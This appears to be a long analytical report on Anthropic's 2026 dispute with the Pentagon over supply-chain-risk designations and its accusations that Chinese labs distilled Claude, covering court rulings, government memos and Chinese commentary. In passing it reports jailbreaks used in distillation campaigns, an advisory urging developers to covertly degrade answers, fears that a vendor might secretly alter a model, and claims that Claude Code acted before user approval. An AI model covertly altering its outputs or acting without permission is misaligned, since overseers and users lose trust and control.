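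The trade group CCIA, in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), argued that the ruling could turn a defence against foreign espionage into a way to coerce suppliers. CCIA represents technology companies and had supported Anthropic in court, so it is not neutral. But the concern follows from the majority's reasoning. Every AI developer decides how its model behaves, and many forbid some uses by contract. If motive does not matter, a supply chain risk differs from an ordinary supplier mainly in whether the Pentagon objects to its terms.

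The two courts' readings of the law are compatible because they interpreted different laws. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Their findings about the government's motive are harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that the government had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

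The timing does not show whether Amodei's refusal of the term or his public criticism led to the blacklisting, because both appeared in the same statement the day before. Michael's memorandum does not show this either, since he listed both the refusal and the hostile press among his reasons. The breadth of the first measures supports Lin's view, because a dispute over a military contract does not explain why Trump ordered every civilian agency to stop using Claude. But the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower FASCSA designation, which is easier to explain as a response to the refusal.

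The courts also differed on whether Anthropic should have had a chance to reply before the Pentagon acted. Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit decision of 18 August about Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. The appeals court held that the Pentagon should have let Hesai respond beforehand, but left the company on the list while the Pentagon reconsidered. Five weeks later, a panel of the same court rejected a similar complaint from Anthropic under a different law. The majority thought that urgency justified acting first, and that any error was harmless because Anthropic had since seen the Pentagon's evidence and failed to change Hegseth's mind.

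### After the September ruling

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it probably would. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

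For now, Anthropic has won against the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but the FASCSA designation still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. Even if Anthropic overturned the designation, the Pentagon would not have to buy from it again. In a BBC report of 5 October, the department said it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products" and removed them from Maven, the Palantir system that helps the military choose targets.

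## Did the accusation win Anthropic support elsewhere in Washington?

The accusation helped the campaign against distillation more than it helped Anthropic itself. Within seven months the White House, the State Department and three security agencies had accused Chinese companies of copying American models, and in July a White House official publicly named Anthropic as a victim. But in June the Commerce Department had barred foreigners from the company's newest models, and the Pentagon kept Claude on its blacklist throughout. Anthropic's relations with the White House improved, mainly because officials wanted Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security holes in software.

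### The first week

Fox News, which had the disclosure early, covered both disputes in one article, most of it about the distillation accusation. Klein told Fox that the Chinese labs' gains had been "meaningful" and "substantial", though Anthropic could not measure them precisely. The last paragraphs covered Hegseth's meeting with Amodei and officials' complaint about the Maduro raid. Fox did not connect the two disputes or quote any lawmaker on either.

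Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. American sceptics tended to object on these grounds or point out that American labs had trained their own models on other people's work. 36Kr's charge that Anthropic was using China to win a contract dispute is harder to find in American coverage.

On the morning of the deadline, Chalfant (2026) quoted three senators on the Pentagon dispute in Semafor's *Debatable*. Angus King of Maine called Anthropic's limits "common sense" because he feared that AI combined with the government's tax and health records could help create a police state. Mike Rounds of South Dakota thought it was too early to decide on more limits, and Tommy Tuberville of Alabama thought the benefits of AI should outweigh calls to restrict it. None of them mentioned Chinese copying. Three senators are a small sample, and others may have linked the two disputes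 elsewhere. But King, the only one of the three who took Anthropic's side, was worried about what the US government might do to Americans, which had nothing to do with the accusation against DeepSeek.

Emil Michael did link the two disputes a week later, and he used the copying as an argument against Anthropic's conditions.

China hawks took the accusation seriously but did not take Anthropic's side in its Pentagon dispute. Dmitri Alperovitch, who co-founded the security company CrowdStrike, said it had "been clear for a while now" that distillation explained part of China's rapid progress. Just Security, which quoted him, published a plan in March for punishing the three companies Anthropic had named. Under the plan, the Commerce Department would first put them on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed foreign companies. This would override the January rule that had opened the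 way for the three to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. If they kept copying, the president could cut them off from American cloud computing and eventually freeze their assets.

### The April memo

The White House responded two months after the disclosure. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing foreign entities, "principally based in China", of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He said the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards. Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called the memo the first major US response to the AI companies' complaints.

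Kratsios made much the same case as Anthropic, including the phrase "industrial-scale campaigns" and the warning about lost safeguards. He added one of the administration's own concerns, that copiers could remove the mechanisms that keep models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". He also conceded, in a passage quoted by Asia Times, that such copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

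News reports on the memo cite Kratsios's statement that the government had information, but describe no evidence that outsiders could check. They also mention no credit to Anthropic, though reporters themselves connected the memo to the company's accusation. Fox Business' *White House accuses China of 'industrial-scale' AI technology theft* mentioned the accusation directly under the headline, and Lawfare went through the February figures before quoting Kratsios.

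A State Department cable of 24 April is better evidence of Anthropic's influence. Satter (2026) reported for Reuters that it was meant to warn of the risks of models distilled from American ones and to "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up". The department told its diplomats to raise the conduct of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, and sent Beijing a formal message. Anthropic had named the same three companies in its disclosure, while OpenAI's complaint in February had centred on DeepSeek and Google had named nobody. Anthropic probably influenced which companies American diplomats complained about, though the government may have had its own intelligence on all three.

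Congress had already gathered some evidence of its own. A week before the memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published an investigation, which ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* summarises. The committee examined two public code repositories for relaying requests to American models. Programmers had copied and modified the repositories about 11,000 times. On Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, vendors openly resold accounts, and the top listings showed 50,000 transactions. Unauthorised users appeared to want Claude more than any other model.

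This outside evidence supports Anthropic's account of the resellers. It is weaker evidence of distillation, since someone who buys a cheap Claude account on Taobao may just want to use Claude.

Kratsios adopted only part of Anthropic's programme. He promised to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate their defences and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable. He announced no penalties and did not take up the argument that distillation was a reason to keep advanced chips from China. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank IAPS, urged the government to add both penalties and chip restrictions. The administration had a diplomatic reason to hold back because Trump was about to visit Beijing. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that even accusing China could complicate the trip.

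### What Congress and CNAS proposed

The day before the memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify which foreign entities had extracted capabilities from American models and who had supplied them with fraudulent accounts, and would require it to publish a list of the attackers. Officials would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, and the president could freeze their assets.

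The committee evidently believed the AI companies, but its bill would require the government to establish the facts itself. Just Security thought this necessary because the debate had relied on "corporate disclosures by the targeted labs", and the public record did not show how much any particular Chinese lab depended on distillation. The bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate. Industry groups worried about the burden on American cloud companies, which would have to screen customers for links to the listed labs.

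CNAS credited Anthropic more openly. In its June study, it took most of its figures on the scale of the copying from Anthropic's disclosure and argued that the existing evidence was "sufficient to consider adversarial distillation a significant strategic threat". It also quoted people in China, including Wang Xiang, a Fudan University researcher who said Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer who appeared to confirm that the practice was widespread. These remarks make the general claim more believable, but they are not about the accounts Anthropic traced.

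CNAS recommended measures to detect and deter the copying, and saw an opportunity to do this in the chain of developers, cloud companies and resellers that carries requests to American models. Each company may be able to see what a customer asks, who the customer claims to be, where the traffic comes from and how it changes over time. But if a lab spreads its requests across several providers, each one sees only a fragment of the activity. Privacy promises and legal limits discourage the providers from pooling what they see. Those limits include antitrust law, because lawyers worry about competitors exchanging information. Anthropic asked Congress to deal with that problem eight days after CNAS published its study.

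### The Alibaba letter

Anthropic made the request in a letter of 10 June to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the chair and the senior Democrat of the Senate Banking Committee, before a hearing on AI. In the letter, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, and with its AI lab, Qwen, of the largest distillation campaign Anthropic had measured. The alleged campaign involved more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a wire story carried by Euronext.

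That is about 640,000 exchanges a day for 45 days, and 1.8 times the total Anthropic had attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax combined. The public learned the figures from news organisations that had seen the letter, and outsiders again had only Anthropic's word for who was behind the accounts. If Anthropic was right, the campaign started the day before Kratsios's memo and ran for six weeks after it, so the White House's warning did not deter the operators. Anthropic's own defences did not keep them out either, as it found about as many fraudulent accounts as it had in February.

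According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), Anthropic asked Congress to use export controls to limit China's access to advanced American computing power, and to clarify antitrust rules so that AI labs could share what they knew about distillation. The company also sent its allegation to White House officials, The Next Web reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

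Kevin Wolf, who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, told Fortune that existing export law did not fit the problem, because a customer who queries a model through an API has not received an export of it. But he thought Anthropic's allegation had given momentum to the idea of updating the controls, and that the Remote Access Security Act, a House bill then in committee, was now more likely to advance. His forecast concerned the Alibaba letter, but it is some evidence that Anthropic's accusations were helping the case for export controls.

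### Mythos and the thaw

The government's treatment of Anthropic did not follow its statements about distillation.

| 2026 | On Chinese distillation | On Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| April | Kratsios's memo (23rd) and the State Department cable (24th) | White House chief of staff meets Amodei (17th) |
| June | Trump orders agencies to protect American models | Commerce Department restricts Anthropic's newest models (12th) and withdraws the order (30th) |
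| July | Kratsios accuses Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable (22nd) | – |
| September | Three agencies name six Chinese companies (8th) | Pentagon reaffirms the blacklisting (3rd), an appeals court upholds it (25th) and Trump dines with Amodei (27th) |

Relations began to improve before the memo, when Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, met Amodei on 17 April. An official had said beforehand that Wiles wanted to ask him about Mythos (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*). The model could find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about. This was valuable to agencies that defend government computers, but Trump had ordered those agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. A source told Axios that the matter had gone up to Wiles because "everyone's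 complaining."

By the end of April, the White House was drafting an executive action that could calm the dispute. A source told Axios the aim was to "save face and bring em back in". Officials were also consulting companies that week on how to deploy Mythos.

The court rulings do not explain the White House meeting well. Lin had blocked Trump's order in March, which removed one obstacle to using Mythos, but the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the Pentagon's other designation only nine days before the meeting. There is also little reason to think the distillation disclosure led to the meeting, since it was nearly two months old and both sides said the meeting was about how they could work together. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House* predicted that any deal would leave out the Pentagon and give civilian agencies access to Mythos.

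In early June, Trump addressed both Chinese copying and the Pentagon's complaint in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that the memorandum told the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster and to protect American models from Chinese distillation. That protection served Anthropic's cause. The memorandum also barred vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying an AI system that American forces depend on unless the government approved, which responded to Michael's fear that a supplier like Anthropic might switch off its model. Trump evidently saw no conflict between accepting Anthropic's warning about China and siding with the Pentagon against the company.

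The administration then used export controls against Anthropic itself. On 12 June, two days after the Alibaba letter, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched days earlier. The ban covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled the models because it was so difficult to sort users by nationality, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

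Anthropic's complaint about Alibaba did not win it much patience from the administration. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had not taken a request to fix problems with the models seriously enough. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* also reported an official claim that Amodei had been unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied this and said that its executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The Commerce Department withdrew the export control order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*.

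### Moonshot and Fable

Kratsios gave Anthropic its clearest public support in July. On the 16th, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Fable 5 in blind tests of front-end (user-interface) coding. David Sacks, who had stepped down as White House AI adviser but still co-chaired a presidential science council, cited K3 as a reason not to regulate American companies. In a statement for Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he warned of "companies seeking regulatory capture", a charge he had made against Anthropic nine months earlier.

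Six days after the release, Kratsios wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He described an internal platform that let Moonshot switch quickly between access methods and avoid detection, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. A day earlier, Bessent had threatened to sanction companies whose models were "stealing from our great companies", according to Quartz (2026).

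A White House official was now treating Anthropic as one of the American companies that needed protecting. But his post concerned a model that did not exist in February, and he again gave no evidence. Evidence matters here because the timeline was short. Fable 5 was on sale for only a few days before the June order and for about two weeks between the end of the order and K3's release, so Moonshot would have had roughly three weeks of normal access to collect Fable's answers and train on them. Developers use such material late in training, which makes this possible but also suggests that Fable could more easily have refined K3 than supplied its basic abilities.

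The accusation also suited the administration's policy. The White House was promoting open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and Moonshot's K3 was about to become one. Kratsios said legitimate distillation played "a vital role" in open innovation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggested that by condemning only covert copying, the administration could act against Chinese companies without broadly restricting open models. Chhabra told the Freeman Spogli Institute podcast that Anthropic "really appreciated" the administration's recent steps.

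### The September advisory

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory on Chinese distillation. They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused in February. The agencies wrote that the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024 through "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation" (quoted in Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026).

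The agencies were much more specific than Kratsios had been. They listed 18 American models, including Fable 5, that Moonshot had distilled for its Kimi models, and four versions of Claude that DeepSeek had used, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They also wrote that DeepSeek's famously low training cost of $5.6 million excluded the cost of data acquired by distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

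Some of the advisory closely matches Anthropic's disclosure, including the resellers and the prompts that asked a model to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer. The agencies may have confirmed Anthropic's findings or merely repeated them, since Anthropic had shared its evidence with the government. They must also have drawn on other developers or intelligence work, because Anthropic cannot see what DeepSeek asked Gemini or xAI's Grok. The advisory is therefore the strongest official support for the accusation, although the agencies presented Anthropic as one of several victims.

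The agencies went further than the public evidence in calling distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. A list of the models a company queried shows what it took, but not how much its own models gained. The agencies were careful about Beijing's role. They thought the campaigns had run "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not say that the government had directed them.

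The agencies recommended that developers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers without telling them. The Next Web objected that an innocent customer under suspicion would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, whose lawyers had spent the summer arguing that Anthropic was dangerous because it might secretly alter a model. The positions are compatible, since the agencies were writing about suspicious accounts on commercial services and the Pentagon about models for its own use, but one part of the department was encouraging AI developers to build a skill that another part feared.

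The advisory brought no penalties. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* called it "an attribution exercise, not an enforcement action" and noted that Trump and Xi were expected to discuss AI later that month.

### "Back on the right side"

Officials gave other reasons for trusting Anthropic again. On 2 September Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, whose department had issued the June order, told Axios, "We trust Anthropic," saying the company had "done what we asked" and was "back on the right side". Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, adds that personality differences had worsened the earlier clash, and that Anthropic had since given its co-founder Tom Brown a larger role in dealing with the White House.

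Michael contradicted Lutnick the next day, posting that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk for the Pentagon and the defence industry. A federal judge had struck down one of the two designations the week before, but the department had not changed its attitude.

On 27 September, two days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, Trump had dinner with Amodei. It was their first one-on-one meeting, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Goddard (2026) in *Trump Dined with the Anthropic CEO*. In the preceding weeks, Trump had repeatedly dismissed Amodei's calls for the industry to slow down. CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) also described their disagreement over AI safeguards, which Amodei wanted and Trump had rejected. On the afternoon of the dinner, Curi (2026) reported in *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White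 House dinner* that Amodei's critics were circulating a briefing designed to make him look bad to the president.

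## How did Chinese media and commentators see Anthropic?

Chinese commentators linked Anthropic's two disputes from the start, while people in Washington mostly argued about them separately. They made the connection because Anthropic had spent months warning Americans about China, and now its own government suddenly saw it as a security risk. Many mocked the company, but some praised it for refusing the Pentagon's terms. A column on a nationalist website argued that Anthropic's positions on China and on the Pentagon came from a single principle.

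### Two surveys and their limits

Two English-language surveys cover the first reactions. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, translated extracts from named outlets soon after the blacklisting. A few weeks later, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US*, which examines articles from social media and from official and semi-official outlets.

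Neither ChinaTalk nor the Atlantic Council says how many articles it covers or how it chose them, and the Atlantic Council leaves most of its commentators unnamed. The evidence from social media is especially thin. ChinaTalk reports that the strongest emotion on Chinese social media was irony, but the only two posts it quotes are Taiwanese, one from Threads and one from the forum PTT. ChinaTalk follows Chinese technology debates closely and may well be right about the mood, but it doesn't give readers enough evidence to check.

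Chinese outlets also publish under censorship, so their articles reflect what the authorities tolerate as well as what writers think. The Atlantic Council itself warns that Beijing gains from making American AI governance look chaotic. The surveys are good evidence that certain arguments were circulating in China, but they don't reliably show how many people believed them.

### From the state press to social media

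Some coverage in the state press was favorable to Anthropic. Yang's *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic* (2026), published on 9 March in the state newspaper China Daily, called the company's stance "principled" and did not mention distillation. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told the newspaper that models like Claude were not predictable or robust enough for lethal autonomous weapons, which is close to Amodei's reason for refusing to allow that use. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said that punishing companies for keeping their safeguards would encourage the industry to "prioritize contracts over constraints".

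China Daily's English edition is written for foreigners, and Anthropic was useful to this story's case against the Pentagon. Mentioning Anthropic's accusation against three Chinese companies would have weakened that case.

The Paper, a state-affiliated news site, treated the dispute as Silicon Valley against Washington, according to ChinaTalk, and noted that more than 550 Google and OpenAI employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic. By late summer, at least one state-linked outlet was much harsher. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, published *Anthropic得了美国病* (2026) ("Anthropic has caught the American disease"), which attributed the company's conduct to a saviour complex that concealed a desire for control.

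Views in the technology press varied more. 36Kr called the disclosure a lobbying document timed for the Pentagon talks, while TMTPost forecast a lasting break between Washington and Silicon Valley. TMTPost and Huxiu, a similar site, also publish outside writers, so a headline on either may not reflect the site's own view. On 17 September Huxiu ran a fairly even-handed profile by Jingxiang Studio, *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面* (2026) ("From leaving OpenAI to refusing the Pentagon: four sides of Anthropic"), which treated the refusal as a test of how much the company would give up for its principles. *Anthropic之恶* ("The evil of Anthropic"), published on TMTPost a day later, said that Anthropic's "AI safety" looked more and more like a business.

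Weijin Research, an independent analyst, had argued before the dispute that putting safety first gave Anthropic a commercial advantage, especially with companies and governments. The blacklisting weakened that argument, because a government customer was punishing Anthropic for the limits it had set. But Yang reported that Claude had topped Apple's App Store after the ban and that Anthropic's revenue had reportedly jumped, so Anthropic may have kept its advantage with other customers.

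A few weeks earlier, social media users had nicknamed the company "AI Thanos", after the film villain who wipes out half of all life, because its new products had caused software shares to fall sharply.

### "The thief crying thief"

Chinese media and commentators repeatedly accused Anthropic of hypocrisy, often with the idiom "the thief crying thief" (贼喊捉贼). Guanxin, a column on the nationalist news and commentary site Guancha, argued that Anthropic had trained its models on internet data it scraped without permission, but called it a foreign attack and asked the government to step in when Chinese companies learned from Claude.

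Anthropic's use of pirated books gave the critics a good example. *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, carefully describes the case. A group of authors sued Anthropic, alleging that it had downloaded about seven million pirated books as training material. In June 2025, a California judge held that fair use, an exception to American copyright law, might cover training on books the company had obtained legally, but let the claims about the pirated copies go ahead. Three months later, Anthropic agreed to a proposed settlement of $1.5 billion.

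Elon Musk soon used the accusation to criticize Anthropic, and Chinese writers readily quoted him. Deep News' *Anthropic Accuses Three Chinese AI Firms of "Illegal Distillation"*, an unsigned English version of a Chinese article, put him in its headline. Musk was an awkward source because his company xAI competes with Anthropic. According to Jinduan's *蒸馏威胁论* (2026) ("The distillation threat theory"), he has also admitted that xAI's model Grok was partly built with data distilled from ChatGPT.

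The Fudan centre added that Americans distil too, citing Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, two early research models trained on answers from OpenAI's models. Its other example, from March 2026, fits less well, because the American coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 itself rather than on K2.5's answers. Moonshot had also released K2.5 openly, so Cursor needed no false accounts. Cursor was at fault for not disclosing that it had used K2.5, which came out when developers found the name in the software's responses.

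In July a commentary on the Shaanxi provincial news site CNWest, *真相丨中国AI靠蒸馏“窃取美国知识产权”？* (2026) ("Truth: does Chinese AI 'steal American intellectual property' through distillation?"), accused Anthropic of copying a Chinese model. Its evidence was that a new Anthropic model had called itself Alibaba's Qwen when asked about its identity. That proves little, as does a Chinese model calling itself Claude, because a model can pick up such a sentence from AI-written text online.

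The accusation may be true even if Anthropic is a hypocrite, because where Anthropic got its books has no bearing on whether fraudulent accounts sent Claude 16 million prompts. Anthropic's original complaint was also fairly narrow. It called distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" and objected to companies that used false accounts to get around its terms and regional restrictions, whereas reading a public web page breaks no such agreement.

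This defence does not cover the pirated books, and it weakened as Anthropic used stronger language. By July Sarah Heck was calling the practice "IP theft". Anthropic defends learning from books as fair use, so it will find it hard to explain why learning from Claude's answers is theft, unless it is objecting to how the copiers got those answers.

A September essay on Huxiu by a group called Wild Editorial Department made that distinction better than most of Anthropic's critics. *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026) ("The founders of China's AI companies are politically foolish") argued that Anthropic had combined three separate complaints under the term "distillation attack": breach of contract, fraud through fake accounts, and the silent forwarding of users' requests across borders. Anthropic had not alleged the last of these in February. The essay argued that Anthropic wanted Congress to outlaw training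 on another model's outputs altogether.

The essayist thought the ethics of distillation were unsettled and that Anthropic should not settle them alone, but was scathing about the Chinese founders. In the essayist's view, they saw themselves as competitors in a global technical race, while Americans saw them as part of China's national strategy. Anthropic's evidence could hurt them even if it would not hold up in court, the essayist argued, because it would scare investors once it reached Congress. The essayist wrote that ByteDance was an exception and had banned distillation because it had learned from its troubles with TikTok how Americans turn a commercial dispute into a security case. The essayist seems to assume that the other companies did distil.

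Jinduan asked whether it would be infringement for a foreign researcher to read every paper GPT-5 had written and then write one just as good. It saw distillation as the same kind of learning, done faster by a machine. The comparison is a fair challenge to the idea that learning from a model's output is wrong in itself, but it doesn't excuse a company that lied about who it was to get 13 million answers.

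### What a closed service can see

Anthropic had cited its tracing of accounts to particular researchers as evidence for its distillation accusation. Guanxin argued that this tracing was a warning to every customer, because a company that can monitor and punish its users in the name of security is a risk to them. The column said Anthropic had accidentally become "the most powerful advertisement for open-source AI".

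ChinaTalk found this a bit presumptuous. Developers of open models also sell access over the internet, and they can monitor their customers' activity about as well as Anthropic can. Users can avoid being monitored this way only by running the model on their own machines.

Privacy depends more on who runs the computers than on whether the model is open. Few people can run the best open models on their own computers. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the largest open-weight model when it came out in April according to the Fudan centre, has 1.6 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary office computer, so most people who use it will have to trust someone else's servers. The developer of a closed model can't always see what customers send it, either. Anthropic cannot see prompts on the Pentagon's systems, and Amazon promises not to share prompts sent through its cloud.

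Guanxin still had a point about trust. Any online service needs records to investigate fraud, but an honest customer cannot easily check how often Anthropic looks at those records or what it looks for.

The privacy charge came up again in the summer, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. On 13 July a contributor to TMTPost wrote in *异教徒Anthropic，与全世界结仇* ("Anthropic the heretic, at odds with the whole world") that the tool contained a hidden system for identifying and blocking Chinese users. China's industry ministry also warned about the program. Yuyuan Tantian then gathered complaints from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In January one developer had seen Claude Code contact a website every few seconds and got no real answer when he asked why. Others said that when Claude Code was about to visit a website, it sent the site's name to Anthropic before the user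 had approved the visit.

This version of the charge is more serious than Guanxin's, because Claude Code runs on the user's computer and can carry out commands there. But readers can't tell from a log of frequent contact alone what the program sent, and Yuyuan Tantian's conclusion that Anthropic wants to see everything goes well beyond such reports. Yuyuan Tantian also complained about a setting that skips permission checks, although users have to turn it on themselves and its name begins with "dangerously". Its complaint about "auto mode", in which Claude Code decides which actions need permission, was fairer. It says Anthropic made auto mode the default on 14 August.

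### The Huawei comparison

Much of the amusement came from the contrast with Anthropic's record on China. The company had cut off Chinese-owned customers and lobbied harder than its rivals to keep advanced chips out of China, and now the Pentagon was giving it a label that Chinese readers associated with Huawei. The Atlantic Council found that Chinese outlets gleefully reported that one of the Silicon Valley companies most vocal about the Chinese threat had become a security threat itself.

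The comparison with Huawei is legally imprecise, because the best-known American bans on the company were based on other laws. It also has no bearing on whether Anthropic's warnings were right, since Hegseth's post in February couldn't affect whether DeepSeek had copied Claude in January.

The D.C. Circuit later added to the irony when it faulted the Pentagon for not hearing from the Chinese company Hesai in advance, then rejected Anthropic's similar complaint.

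ChinaTalk also saw irony in Washington threatening to prosecute an American company for refusing to help with mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, after warning for years that China would use AI for both. It wrote that, for Chinese readers, this was evidence that Trump's talk of democratic AI was more about competitive advantage than principle.

That description overstates the threat. Trump warned of criminal consequences if Anthropic obstructed the phase-out of its products, and the Pentagon said throughout that it wanted only lawful uses. But Amodei objected that the law permits too much surveillance, so the Pentagon's assurance does not fully remove the irony.

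### Did Anthropic's warnings about China strengthen the government's hand?

The most substantial criticism in the Atlantic Council's survey concerned American AI companies' use of national security language. The companies tell Washington that their technology is vital to the contest with China, hoping to gain contracts, friendly rules and protection from Chinese rivals. But if a technology is vital to national security, the government has a strong reason to control it and starts to see the supplier's conditions as an obstacle.

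Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and commentators used the comparison against him. They argued that no government would let a nuclear weapons manufacturer decide how the armed forces may use its weapons, so anyone who accepts the comparison should expect the government to want the final say over AI too.

The Pentagon's conduct fits this argument fairly well. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Claude as a national resource, and in June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's own models. Four days after that order, TMTPost ran *讽刺：Anthropic求监管，第一个被监管“反噬”* ("Irony: Anthropic asked for regulation and was the first to be bitten by it"). Guancha's Xinzhi Observatory column also covered the order in *美国禁止境外获取Mythos，AI“意识觉醒”危机来了？* (2026) ("America bars foreigners from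 Mythos: is a crisis of AI 'awakening' here?"), noting that the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic.

It is much less clear that Anthropic's language caused the Pentagon's demand. Hegseth wanted every AI supplier to allow all lawful uses, including companies that had said less about China. The military depended on Claude because it was useful and already installed on classified networks, and would presumably have wanted to use it without Anthropic's restrictions even if Amodei had never mentioned North Korea. His rhetoric probably made the government's claim easier to justify, and it weakened any argument by Anthropic that AI was an ordinary product.

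Some commentators went further and said the state always wins against a company's ethics. They cited Anthropic's February change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for developing more dangerous models. Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause training whenever a new model's capabilities reached certain danger thresholds.

This is poor evidence for their claim. The Pentagon wanted different contract terms and had not asked Anthropic to train models faster. Anthropic attributed the change to competition, saying it made little sense to bind itself while rivals pressed ahead. That suggests the market can weaken a company's ethics, which is worrying, but in the same month Anthropic refused a direct demand from the state and accepted the consequences.

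In September the Chinese financial news service Cailianshe's *美国防部高官公开驳斥AI“末日论”，称担忧源于对变革的恐惧* (2026) ("Senior Pentagon official publicly rejects AI 'doomsday' talk, blames fear of change") reported that a California judge had ruled for Anthropic. It correctly explained that the ruling removed only one of two designations. Two weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other.

The researcher Gao Lingyun concluded more broadly that "national security" had become a political tool for making companies serve the government. Other analysts asked why foreigners should trust American AI if Washington can compel Anthropic. American officials have long made a similar argument about Chinese technology, which they distrust because Chinese law can compel companies to help the intelligence services.

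Foreign customers have good reason to ask, but the two cases differ in what a company can do when it objects. Anthropic refused in public, sued the government and won a good part of its case. In one of the Taiwanese posts that ChinaTalk quotes, the writer asks whether DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, would dare tell the Chinese army which uses of his model were off limits.

### The Xinzhi Observatory reading

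The best defence of Anthropic's consistency appeared on Guancha, which also carried Guanxin's attack. In the weeks after the blacklisting, Xinzhi Observatory argued that the company's hostility to Chinese distillation and its refusal of the Pentagon's terms came from the same fear. According to the piece, in ChinaTalk's translation, Amodei starts from the belief that "highly capable AI is inherently dangerous", whichever country has it, and that without constraints anyone could use it for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

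The column traced this view to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, the idea that the distant future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. People influenced by these ideas often worry that AI could do irreversible harm once it passes a certain level of ability, so they want the constraints in place before then. Anthropic "draws red lines in both directions" because distillation removes constraints and a contract for all lawful uses would remove two of them.

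Xinzhi Observatory partly faulted Anthropic, saying it had taken part in America's technology contest with China by using the language of national security against Chinese companies. But it thought the company was mainly worried about the spread of dangerous capabilities and was not hostile to any particular nation.

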